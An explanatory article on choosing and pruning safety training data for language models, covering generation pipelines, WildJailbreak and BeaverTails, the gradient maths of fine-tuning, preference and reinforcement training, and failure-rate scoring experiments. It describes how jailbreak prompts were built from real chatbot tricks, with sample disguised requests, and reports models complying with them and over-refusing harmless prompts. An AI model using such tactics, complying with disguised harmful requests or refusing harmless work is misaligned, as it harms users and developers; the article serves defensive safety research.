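# Selecting informative examples for safety training data of language models

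## How safety training data is generated and where examples are removed

In safety training, developers teach a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This follows pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Each safety training example contains a prompt and usually a response that the model should learn to give. Writing examples by hand is slow and expensive. Language models can generate hundreds of thousands of them, but that is far more than a model needs, and many show behaviour the model already has or repeat other examples in the set. Choosing which examples to keep is called data selection, and removing the rest, before or during training, is called pruning.

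The simplest reason to prune safety data is to save compute. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues needed 289.2 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train a model on all 262,000 items of WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Training the same model on 2,400 items they had selected or rewritten took 0.99 GPU-hours. Most of the direct evidence on pruning safety data comes from open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Outsiders know much less about the largest models, whose makers kept their safety training data closed even when they released the models, as Jiang, Rao and colleagues pointed out in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024).

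### From a written policy to a pool of examples

A typical pipeline starts from a list of harms or a written policy. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes one from IBM Research, using the example of a tourism application that gets questions about alcohol. One entry in the application's policy covers requests from or about minors who want beer. It lists what a reply cannot contain, such as ways around age verification, and what it may contain, such as the legal drinking age or a polite refusal.

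A generator model receives the forbidden content in a template, along with a few sample prompts, and writes new prompts that try to elicit that content. Each new prompt goes through two checks before any response is generated. First, a program compares its wording with the samples and earlier generated prompts using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and deletes near-duplicates. Then a classifier, IBM's Granite Guardian, checks the prompt against the policy and keeps it only if it is classified as unsafe. For example, the classifier would keep a message from a sixteen-year-old who wants to buy beer without showing identification, but remove a tourist's question about the drinking age.

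Next, a model writes a response to the retained prompt, in this case a refusal that might mention the legal age, and Granite Guardian keeps the pair only if it classifies the response as safe. A model or classifier that labels responses as harmful, safe or a refusal is called a judge. A retained response is called the reference response, which the trained model will learn to imitate. The process repeats with new samples until the pool reaches the size the developer asked for.

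Baracaldo and colleagues have good reason to filter prompts strictly. Every surviving prompt gets a refusal, so a harmless prompt that passed the filter would teach the model to refuse harmless things. But they noticed that the filter also removed benign prompts worded similarly to malicious ones. These prompts are valuable if they come with a helpful answer, but to include them, a pipeline has to produce them in a separate branch.

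Unlike the methods described so far, *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) selects prompts using the target model, which is the model the developer is going to train. It too generates prompts from a written policy, but it then has the target model answer each one twice, once with the policy in its input and once without. It measures how much more probability the model, without the policy, assigns to its default answer than to the policy-guided one, and keeps the prompts with the largest gap. Wu, Fang and colleagues reason that prompts the model already handles safely give little training signal, while badly constructed ones add noise.

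Examples can also be removed because no good response is available for them. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the target model and chose a safe one as the reference response. They removed any prompt for which all 64 were harmful. This removed only 5 of 5,000 prompts for one model and 8 for another, but these were the prompts on which the model did worst. The pipeline in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) repairs such failures instead of silently removing the prompts.

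### What the pools contain

Most studies of selection do not build a pool from scratch. They draw on public ones, above all WildJailbreak and BeaverTails.

WildJailbreak, the dataset that Jiang and colleagues released with their paper, contains the three kinds of item that a safety pool can hold. One kind is plainly harmful requests. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 of these across 13 risk categories, including a request for a list of undercover operatives now working abroad, and GPT-3.5 generated the refusals.

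The next group consists of 82,728 disguised harmful requests, or jailbreaks. To make them, the team first searched real chat logs for the tricks people use on chatbots and found about 105,000 instances, which fell into some 5,700 clusters. Two models then rewrote the plain requests using two to seven randomly drawn tricks each, and filters removed rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful. One prompt that passed the filters is presented as part of a memory-recovery study and asks the model to fill in a table of a named patient's therapy sessions.

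The remaining items are harmless requests that look harmful, each with an answer that complies. Of these, 50,050 are direct, such as a question about how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. Another 78,706 are written like jailbreaks, such as a long prompt with imaginary constraints and a coded language whose actual question is why left-handed people might face bias.

Some responses repeat because each disguised request is paired with the refusal written for its plain original. The 82,728 disguised prompts come from at most 50,050 plain ones, so many refusals must appear more than once. The wording is also formulaic. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, counted two-word sequences in a sample of about 100,000 WildJailbreak safety responses. Distinct sequences made up 4.8% of the total, compared with 20.5% in general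 instruction data.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* from questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. For the first release, of about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs, they had Alpaca-7B, an early open model, answer each question several times. Crowdworkers checked every pair against 14 categories of harm, labelled it safe or unsafe, and ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The full release is usually described as having about 334,000 items, which is somewhat misleading for anyone training on them because it counts annotations. Ji and colleagues report 99,734 unique pairs, built on 16,851 unique prompts, with an average of 3.34 annotations per pair.

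About 55% of the entries in BeaverTails are labeled unsafe, so a developer looking for responses to imitate has to discard those before selecting further. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on the safe-or-unsafe label about 82% of the time, so many entries are doubtful cases. In Li and colleagues' comparison of datasets, WildJailbreak has items aimed at over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but BeaverTails does not. A result about pruning one of these datasets may therefore not hold for the other.

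### How the examples enter training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use such data. Training on a prompt and its reference response raises the probability the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of that response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls this a per-token update. The model gets one answer to learn, with no information about which answers would be worse.

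Preference training supplies that information. Each example has two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used version, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

In reinforcement learning, the target model writes its own responses during training, a scorer grades them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer is often a reward model trained on preference pairs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a variant called group relative policy optimisation, which samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

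Whether an example is bad depends on the training method. A response that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful answer anyway is a serious error in supervised fine-tuning, because the model will learn to copy it, but it can be useful as the worse response in a preference pair. Reinforcement learning of the kind just described has no reference response in the data, so any faults would be in the prompts and the scorer. Most of the selection studies use supervised fine-tuning, so their conclusions about faulty responses apply most directly to that method.

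### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Nearly every experiment reports the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful response from the model, so lower is safer. The rate depends on which prompts the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed per prompt, and which judge decided what counts as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates compare different quantities. For instance, sampling many responses to a prompt and counting only the worst measures something different from sampling one.

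This problem arises easily with WildJailbreak, which also has a test set. Gupta and colleagues report an attack success rate of 11.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any further training, and Wu and colleagues report 62.26% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gap doesn't show that the Qwen model is five times as easy to break, because one figure comes from a majority vote of three classifiers and the other from a single, different classifier. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because the prompts and the judge stay the same.

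A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. Over-refusal often affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, Liu and colleagues report that the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct declined to answer "How can I smash my exam next week?" Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses, commonly on XSTest, a hand-written set of safe questions containing alarming words. Some papers instead report the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, in which case higher is better.

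### Four reasons to drop an example

An example may be wrong because its prompt is labeled harmful but is innocent, or because its reference response does what it should refuse to do. Jiang and colleagues found that some refusals in an existing instruction dataset began by declining and ended by complying, and they removed every refusal from that dataset before adding their own. Whether an example is wrong depends on its text and the policy, not on the target model, so one careful check is enough for every model later trained on the data, as long as the policy doesn't change. For example, the IBM tools include a second alcohol policy for places that prohibit alcohol entirely, and under that policy a list of good bars for an adult tourist becomes a violation.

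An example is redundant if it adds little once similar examples are in the training set. The same example may be well worth keeping if its near-duplicate is deleted. A developer can look for repeated wording without using the target model, but has to compare each example with the rest of the pool, and each change to the pool can change which examples are redundant. Removing too many examples risks reducing coverage, the number of distinct kinds of harm, tactic or situation in the data.

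Training on safety examples may damage a model's other abilities and behaviours. When Wu and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safe demonstrations, the model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 62.26% to 13.67%. However, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems also fell, from 53.4% to 40.4%, and the share of XSTest questions it answered fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. The drop in mathematics is a case of forgetting, the loss of an ability or behaviour that the model had before a round of training. This kind of damage is hard to trace to individual examples, because each one may be correct and distinct from the others while the mixture as a whole causes the problem. In that case, adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones could help more than removing any.

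Finally, the model may already handle the example. To check, a developer samples several responses, called rollouts, from the target model to the same prompt. The prompt's failure rate is the share of rollouts that a judge labels as wrong, for example harmful. (The attack success rate, by contrast, is computed over a whole set of test prompts.) Prompts with a failure rate at or near zero are called solved prompts and are the obvious candidates for removal.

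Whether a prompt counts as solved depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues gave two models the same 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave no harmful response in 64 rollouts on 2,607 of them, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 2,504. The totals are close, but they don't indicate how many prompts appear on both lists. Gupta and colleagues describe their score as "model-conditioned": it identifies the prompts on which a particular model fails and does not establish that a prompt is hard in itself. Li and colleagues note the same limitation in selection methods that use a model's internal information, because developers must recalculate the scores for each new model. Further training can also turn an unsolved prompt into a solved one, so a list may go out of date even for the model that produced it. Scoring 5,000 prompts with 64 rollouts each requires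 320,000 responses from each target model, and Gupta and colleagues ran three classifiers on every response.

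## Why a solved example adds little to training

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error on that example fastest. An example with a gradient near zero barely changes the model, yet processing it takes as much computation as any other example of the same length. In one common form of reinforcement learning, solved prompts have near-zero gradients because of how the gradient is calculated. In supervised fine-tuning and preference training, however, a prompt that the model already handles well can still change it considerably.

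### Supervised fine-tuning

At each position in a response, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −log q, where q is the probability of the next token in the reference response. In terms of the logits:

loss = −(logit of the reference token) + log(sum of e^logit over all tokens)

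The derivative of the first term is −1 with respect to the reference token's logit and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to any token's logit is that token's predicted probability. So the gradient for each logit is the token's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token, as Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite note in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021).

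If the reference token has a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its logit is −0.01, and the gradients on all the other logits add up to 0.01. At a probability of 0.1, these values are ninety times as large, at −0.9 and 0.9. A parameter's gradient is the sum of these logit gradients, each multiplied by the parameter's effect on that logit, so small logit gradients usually mean a small update. Paul and colleagues prove that, at any one training step, removing an example changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the size of the removed example's gradient. An example with a large gradient can still have little effect, because gradients from different examples can cancel out.

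The gradient depends on the reference response, whereas the failure rate is measured on responses the model writes itself. Suppose the target model always declines to write a phishing email with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reference response begins "As a responsible assistant". The failure rate is zero, but if the model gives "As" a probability of 0.02, the gradient on that token's logit is −0.98, slightly larger in magnitude than in the hard case above. Training on this example changes how the model words its refusals but does not make it safer. A model trained on thousands of solved prompts from WildJailbreak may mostly learn how GPT-3.5 words its refusals.

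Taking the reference response from the target model's own rollouts, as Gupta and colleagues did, removes most of this effect. If a developer draws a response at random from the model, the gradient averages to zero over many draws, because each token appears as the reference token exactly as often as the model predicts it. This holds when the developer picks a safe response to a solved prompt, because every rollout is safe and none are excluded. On a prompt with some failures, the developer excludes the harmful rollouts, so the average is no longer zero and training shifts probability toward the safe responses. A single draw from a solved prompt still shifts the model toward that draw's wording, but these shifts have no consistent direction across draws.

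### Preference training

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen copy of that model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). β controls how strongly training holds the model near that copy. The reward margin m is the better response's reward minus the worse one's.

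The loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −σ(−m), so each pair's gradient has the weight

σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m)

This weight is 0.018 for a pair with a margin of 4, 0.5 at a margin of 0, and 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model has moved in the wrong direction. The pair at −2 counts about 49 times as much as the pair at 4. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the weight could make the model's output degenerate.

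Solved pairs normally start with a weight of 0.5, like every other pair. The model in training begins as an exact copy of the frozen model, so all rewards and margins are zero. This is true even if the model is already a million times likelier to give the refusal than the harmful answer, because the margin measures only how far training has moved the model on that pair. With β at 0.1, a margin of 4 means that the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. That is less extreme than it looks, because it is spread over responses of several hundred tokens, but a solved pair can still affect the model's updates for some time.

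As in supervised fine-tuning, raising the probability of a refusal that is already near certain has little effect. But the other half of the update lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and the gradient on an improbable token's logit is close to its maximum in that half. A developer who wants solved pairs to have no influence therefore has to remove them from the data, because the weight does not eliminate their influence early in training.

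*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases a selection method on a similar observation. Earlier methods kept the pairs whose two responses a separate reward model scored furthest apart. Zhang and colleagues object that such a pair adds little to training if the target model already has the same preference. Their score estimates the size of a pair's gradient from how likely the current target model is to give each response. It leaves out the frozen copy, so unlike the DPO margin, it can distinguish pairs before training begins. The method also avoids generating responses for most of the candidate prompts. It cut total computation to about a third on three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with no loss of performance across 13 tasks.

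### Reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gives each rollout in a prompt's group an advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that rollout's probability. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, write the formula as

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a judge gives each of eight rollouts a reward of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is harmful. If all eight are safe, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. If one is harmful, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The harmful rollout then has an advantage of −2.65, and each safe rollout has an advantage of 0.38.

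The model learns from a prompt only when its group of rollouts includes both successes and failures. With failure rate p and group size G, all the rollouts fail with probability p^G and all succeed with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability that the group includes both is therefore 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Failure rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
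| 0.02 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.98 | 15% | 28% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model fails 98% of the time produces a mixed group as rarely as one it fails 2% of the time. This is a problem for safety training because the prompt with the 98% failure rate is among the most important in the pool.

Solved prompts make training worse when the judge makes errors. If the model never fails on a prompt but the judge wrongly labels 2% of its responses as harmful, about 15% of groups of eight responses will have mixed rewards. In a group with one such error, the mislabeled response gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is good. Discarding groups with identical rewards doesn't remove these groups, because their rewards differ. Mathematics problems with checkable answers, which most of the studies below use, have much less of this noise.

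Many versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, a term that penalises the model for moving away from its starting version. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of this term alone by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on 190 mathematics problems that the model had either always or never solved in 512 rollouts per problem. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. Such prompts can therefore limit drift, which is relevant to forgetting, even though they teach the model nothing new.

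### Discarding solved prompts during training

As training succeeds, more prompts become solved, so fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the update and the gradient becomes noisier. Yu and colleagues addressed this with dynamic sampling. Their program generates 16 responses for each prompt, scores them, and discards every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong. It repeats this with new prompts until it has a full batch of prompts that each have both right and wrong responses, then updates the model.

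Yu and colleagues added this step last, after four other changes to GRPO, and it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. None of the other changes added as many points, although the gain might have differed if the changes had been made in another order. Each update required generating more responses, but training took fewer updates, and they say that total training time hardly changed.

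*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the "steps" in published results usually count updates, while the number of sampling rounds can be, for instance, five times as high. It also calculates how many responses are needed on average by a variant that keeps sampling the same prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. For a failure rate of p, the expected number is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5 and about 50 at p = 0.02.

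Tests of difficulty filtering have had mixed results:

- *ReNCE* (2026) supports stricter filtering. Its authors, who used a contrastive training method instead of GRPO, got better results from training only on prompts with at least 50% wrong rollouts than from just dropping the uniform groups. They also permanently removed any prompt that the model got right more than 80% of the time.
- In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 with ordinary GRPO and 70.6 with the filter. The difference is small, but the authors left the filter out of their experiments with larger models.
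- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked at around step 75. Its authors suggest that the filter removes correct responses and leaves only inferior ones to compare. This doesn't fit the method as Yu and colleagues describe it, which drops whole groups and leaves mixed ones intact, so the cause of the result is unclear.

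A more basic criticism is that the filter also removes hard prompts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured this over five training runs, with prompts sorted beforehand into easy, learnable and "unlearnable". The filter discarded easy prompts 21% of the times they appeared, learnable prompts 53% and unlearnable prompts 68%. The unlearnable prompts that got through received updates scaled about 17% larger, on average, than those for easy prompts, because updates are divided by the group's standard deviation, which is small when only one attempt in eight succeeds.

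*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's fixed group size narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, and proposes more rollouts for hard prompts so that a rare success is more likely to appear. In safety training, this would mean sampling more responses to prompts the model nearly always answers harmfully, until one is a refusal that training can reinforce.

Dynamic sampling also has to generate responses before it can reject them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead predicts each prompt's success rate and generates responses only for prompts in the middle range. Other methods use a prompt's history. According to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), GRESO skips a prompt with a probability that rises with each consecutive group of responses that all receive the same reward. Several of the methods that *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) reviews aim for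 a success rate p near one half, where the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, p(1 − p), is greatest.

### Earlier results from image classifiers

Researchers tried dropping easy examples when training image classifiers years before they tried it with chat models. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded whether a network classified each training image correctly every time the image came up. They counted each change from correct to incorrect as a forgetting event. Across five runs, the network learned and never forgot 91.7% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 31.3% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

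The team then removed images in order, starting with the least forgotten, and trained new networks on the rest. They could remove 30% of CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing images at random reduced accuracy much sooner. In another test, training on images that the network tended to forget also largely preserved its accuracy on the ones it never forgot. This suggests that the easy images were dispensable partly because networks could learn the same things from the harder ones.

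However, a high score can also mean that an example is mislabelled. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the images random labels, the mislabelled images were among the most forgotten. A rule that keeps the hardest examples will therefore also keep mislabelled ones.

Forgetting counts are available only after most of a training run. To get a score sooner, Paul and colleagues trained ten networks for a few passes through the data and averaged the size of the error derived above, predicted probabilities minus target. With this score, called EL2N, they removed half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has a hundred classes, they could remove about a quarter with little or no loss. Leaving out a few of the highest-scoring images improved the results, especially with noisy labels. In the first version of the paper, they also reported that a related score worked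 before any training, but this result came from a software bug and they withdrew it.

Both scores fail badly when a developer keeps only a small part of the data. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, reran them on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on everything reaches 95.3%:

| Share removed | Random removal | Forgetting events | EL2N |
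|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| 70% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| 90% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 38.7% |

Paul and colleagues, who had seen a similar drop, suspected that the hardest examples leave out whole groups of ordinary cases. That would be a concern for anyone cutting a safety pool from hundreds of thousands of items to a few thousand. In *Accelerating Deep Learning with Dynamic Data Pruning*, Raju, Daruwalla and Lipasti (2021) found that even choosing a new random subset every ten passes beat both fixed selections at high pruning rates. They also found that computing either score first nearly doubled the total running time.

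In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) tried to separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. They trained a small second model on held-out data and scored each example by its reducible loss, which is the main model's current loss minus the second model's loss. An example that the main model has already learned scores low because its current loss is low. A mislabelled example also scores low, because both models have a high loss on it. High-scoring examples are those that the main model gets wrong but that the second model could learn to predict from similar data.

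In an experiment with 10% of CIFAR-10's labels corrupted, training on the examples with the highest loss ended at 28% accuracy, ordinary training at 85%, and training on examples selected by reducible loss at 91%. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with many wrong labels, selecting by reducible loss took on average 18 times fewer steps than ordinary training.

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found no such benefit for language models. They pretrained BERT, an early language model, for fixed budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours, and counted the time each method spent selecting examples as part of its budget. Selecting by reducible loss or by high loss did not beat ordinary training on validation loss with any of three datasets. Ordinary training kept up even when they left selection time out of the budget. The two studies differ in their data as well as in how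 they treat selection time, since Clothing-1M is unusually noisy and repetitive. A synthetic safety pool with thousands of near-identical refusals may be closer to Clothing-1M than to the varied text used to train BERT, but neither study tested such a pool.

### When to keep hard examples and when to keep easy ones

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that whether to keep hard or easy examples depends on how much data there is to begin with. The paper analysed a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. A teacher perceptron labels random points, and a second perceptron learns from them. Points near the boundary are hard and points far from it are easy. When the initial dataset is large relative to the number of parameters, keeping the hardest points gives a lower error than keeping the same number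 at random. When the dataset is small, keeping the hardest points is worse than random, and keeping the easiest is best.

Easy points show a learner roughly where the boundary lies. Until it has that rough position, hard points, which show the exact one, are of little use. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard examples, as the amount of data grows, in a standard image network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. They suggest that earlier studies missed it because those studies all started from large datasets.

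The best choice of examples also depends on the quality of the labels. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) extended the theory to labels from an imperfect source. They proved that, with abundant data and a reliable way of ranking examples, it is best to keep hard examples if the labels are excellent and easy ones if the labels are poor. In their simulations, which combined scarce or abundant data with good or poor labels, training on just the hard examples beat training on all of them only when the data was abundant and the labels were good.

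Dohmatob and colleagues use this to explain results on mathematical reasoning that seem to conflict. A model trained on 1,000 problems selected from a pool of 59,000 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, while training on the whole pool gave 53.3%. But in another study, scores on only the hardest AIME questions rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They attribute the difference to the base model already being strong on typical questions but weak on the hardest ones. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing other groups' results, which came from different datasets.

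If the pattern carries over to safety data, easy examples of plainly harmful requests should be fairly safe to remove, because such requests are plentiful and chat models already refuse most of them. A newly discovered jailbreak tactic with only a few dozen examples is closer to the scarce case, so its easy examples may be worth keeping. So far this is an extrapolation from image networks and linear models trained from scratch to models that have already learned a great deal before safety training starts.

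### Difficulty scores that disagree

All of this advice assumes that a difficulty score measures difficulty. In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) checked this by separating the information a selection method uses about each example, such as its loss or gradient, from the rule that uses this information to select examples. They trained more than 1,200 small language models on tasks that included hate speech detection.

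One popular method groups examples by the model's internal activations and keeps those farthest from the centre of their group, on the theory that unusual examples are hard. When Du and colleagues plotted its choices on artificial data, most were easy points that the model classified correctly and that lay far from the boundary. They then compared this method with another that keeps examples where the model gives a low probability to the correct answer during training. Each method selected 30% of the data, and the overlap between their selections was close to the 30% expected from two random selections.

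The information a method used affected which examples it chose more than its selection rule did. On the hate speech data, the distance method's choices using gradients and using activations overlapped by only 26%. Two rules that both used gradients, one meant to find difficult examples and the other relevant ones, shared 79% of their choices.

Selection methods often did worse than random selection outside the setting they were designed for. Two of the difficulty methods were competitive only when they kept more than 30% of the data, and below that they did about as well as random selection. A low difficulty score is therefore weak evidence that the target model has solved a prompt. To find out, a developer has to sample the model's responses.

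## Scoring prompts by how often the model fails

The most direct way to find solved prompts is to measure each prompt's failure rate on the target model over a fixed number of rollouts, K. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, has to be above zero, or all K rollouts will be identical. The developer then drops every prompt with a failure rate of zero, ranks the rest from highest failure rate to lowest, and trains on as many from the top as the budget allows.

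Suppose a developer samples 64 responses to the WildJailbreak prompt about a patient's therapy sessions, and 16 of them fill in the table. The failure rate is 25%, so the developer keeps the prompt and can use any of the 48 safe responses as its reference response. If none of the 64 had filled in the table, the developer would drop the prompt, because training on it would mostly produce weak or directionless updates.

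### Self-Mined Hardness

Gupta and colleagues scored their 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts this way, with 64 rollouts per prompt at a temperature of 1. They used the majority label of three classifiers because each one makes its own mistakes on long role-play prompts. The prompts fell into these groups:

| Failure rate | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,607 | 2,504 |
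| Above 0, below 5% | 741 | 700 |
| 5% to 10% | 502 | 465 |
| 10% to 20% | 339 | 360 |
| 20% to 40% | 370 | 406 |
| 40% to 60% | 197 | 267 |
| 60% to 80% | 124 | 174 |
| 80% to below 100% | 115 | 116 |
| 100% | 5 | 8 |

The 8B model failed sometimes but not always on 2,388 prompts, which made them usable for training. Their failure rates were heavily skewed toward the low end. The model failed less than 10% of the time on more than half of these prompts, including roughly 470 on which it failed exactly once in 64 rollouts. It failed 60% of the time or more on only 239.

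From the usable prompts, each paired with one of its safe rollouts, and a supply of harmless prompts, the team built five training sets, or arms:

- **Hard** contains the usable prompts, with the highest failure rate first.
- **Random** contains the same prompts and responses in random order.
- **Control** contains ordinary harmless prompts, each with one of the model's own responses.
- **Hard-Mixed** alternates the Hard sequence with harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Each harmless prompt comes with a rollout in which the model answered it.
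- **Random-Mixed** does the same with the Random sequence.

The training program read each set in order, without shuffling, and Gupta and colleagues measured the models after half of the usable prompts. By then, the Hard arm had trained on the hardest half of the pool and the Random arm on a random half. The cutoff corresponds to a failure rate of about 9% on the 8B model and 12.5% on the 3B model. The team chose it after looking at the distribution, reasoning that the models fail too rarely on the remaining prompts to learn much from them.

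The table gives the results on WildJailbreak's test prompts, with over-refusal measured on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: over-refusal | 3B: attack success | 3B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
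| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

When the training set contained only harmful prompts, the choice of prompts hardly mattered. Both arms brought the attack success rate close to zero, and both produced models that refused most harmless prompts resembling a jailbreak. The 8B model also refused 32% of ordinary harmless requests after the Hard arm, up from 4.5% before training. The Control arm had a much smaller effect, so the harmful prompts, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused most of the over-refusal.

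In the mixed arms, training on the hardest half led to an attack success rate of 5.1% on the 8B model, compared with 7.9% for a random half, and 3.4% compared with 6.8% on the 3B model. But over-refusal was higher with the hardest half, at 49% compared with 30% on the 8B model. It was also higher for both models on a second test set of jailbreak-like harmless prompts, while on ordinary harmless requests neither arm was consistently better.

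On the 8B model, choosing the hardest prompts improved safety by 2.8 percentage points but raised over-refusal by 19 points. A model that had only become more likely to refuse would show the same pattern, so the result doesn't establish that training on hard prompts makes a model any better at recognising harm. A fairer comparison would add harmless prompts to the Hard-Mixed arm until its over-refusal matched that of Random-Mixed, and then compare attack success. Gupta and colleagues did not do this, and they conclude only that selection shifts the balance between the two kinds of error. They suggest that the model may learn finer distinctions from the easier prompts in the random half, which is a reason to be careful about dropping easy prompts.

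The differences are also small relative to the noise. Each arm ran once, with one random seed. On the 3B model, the Control arm cut attack success from 20.1% to 11.8% with no harmful prompts in its data. That 8.3-point drop is more than twice the 3.4-point gap between the mixed arms. The gap points the same way on both models, which is somewhat reassuring. The Hard arm also trained on its hardest prompts first, so the comparison tests the order of the prompts as well as their selection.

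The experiment does not test whether solved prompts are safe to drop. Both the Hard and the Random arm draw on the 2,388 prompts that the model sometimes failed, and no arm trains on the 2,607 that it never failed. The experiment also lacks the natural baseline for judging whether the scoring is worthwhile, which is a random draw from all 5,000 prompts. About 52% of the prompts in such a draw would be solved ones.

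### A pilot that includes solved prompts

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment that does include solved prompts. They studied which safety examples best prevent the loss of safety that can follow when a developer fine-tunes a chat model on an ordinary task such as mathematics. They gave harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset, to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they separated the prompts it already refused from those it answered harmfully. They then replaced every reference response with the same sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request."

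Training on the failed prompts led to a lower attack success rate than training on the refused ones, for all three models and on three sets of harmful test prompts. Because every example has the same response, the prompts alone account for the difference. In most comparisons of hard and easy data, the responses also differ in length, style or the model that wrote them. The result also fits the account of gradients in the previous section, since a model that already refuses a prompt gives a stock refusal a fairly high probability.

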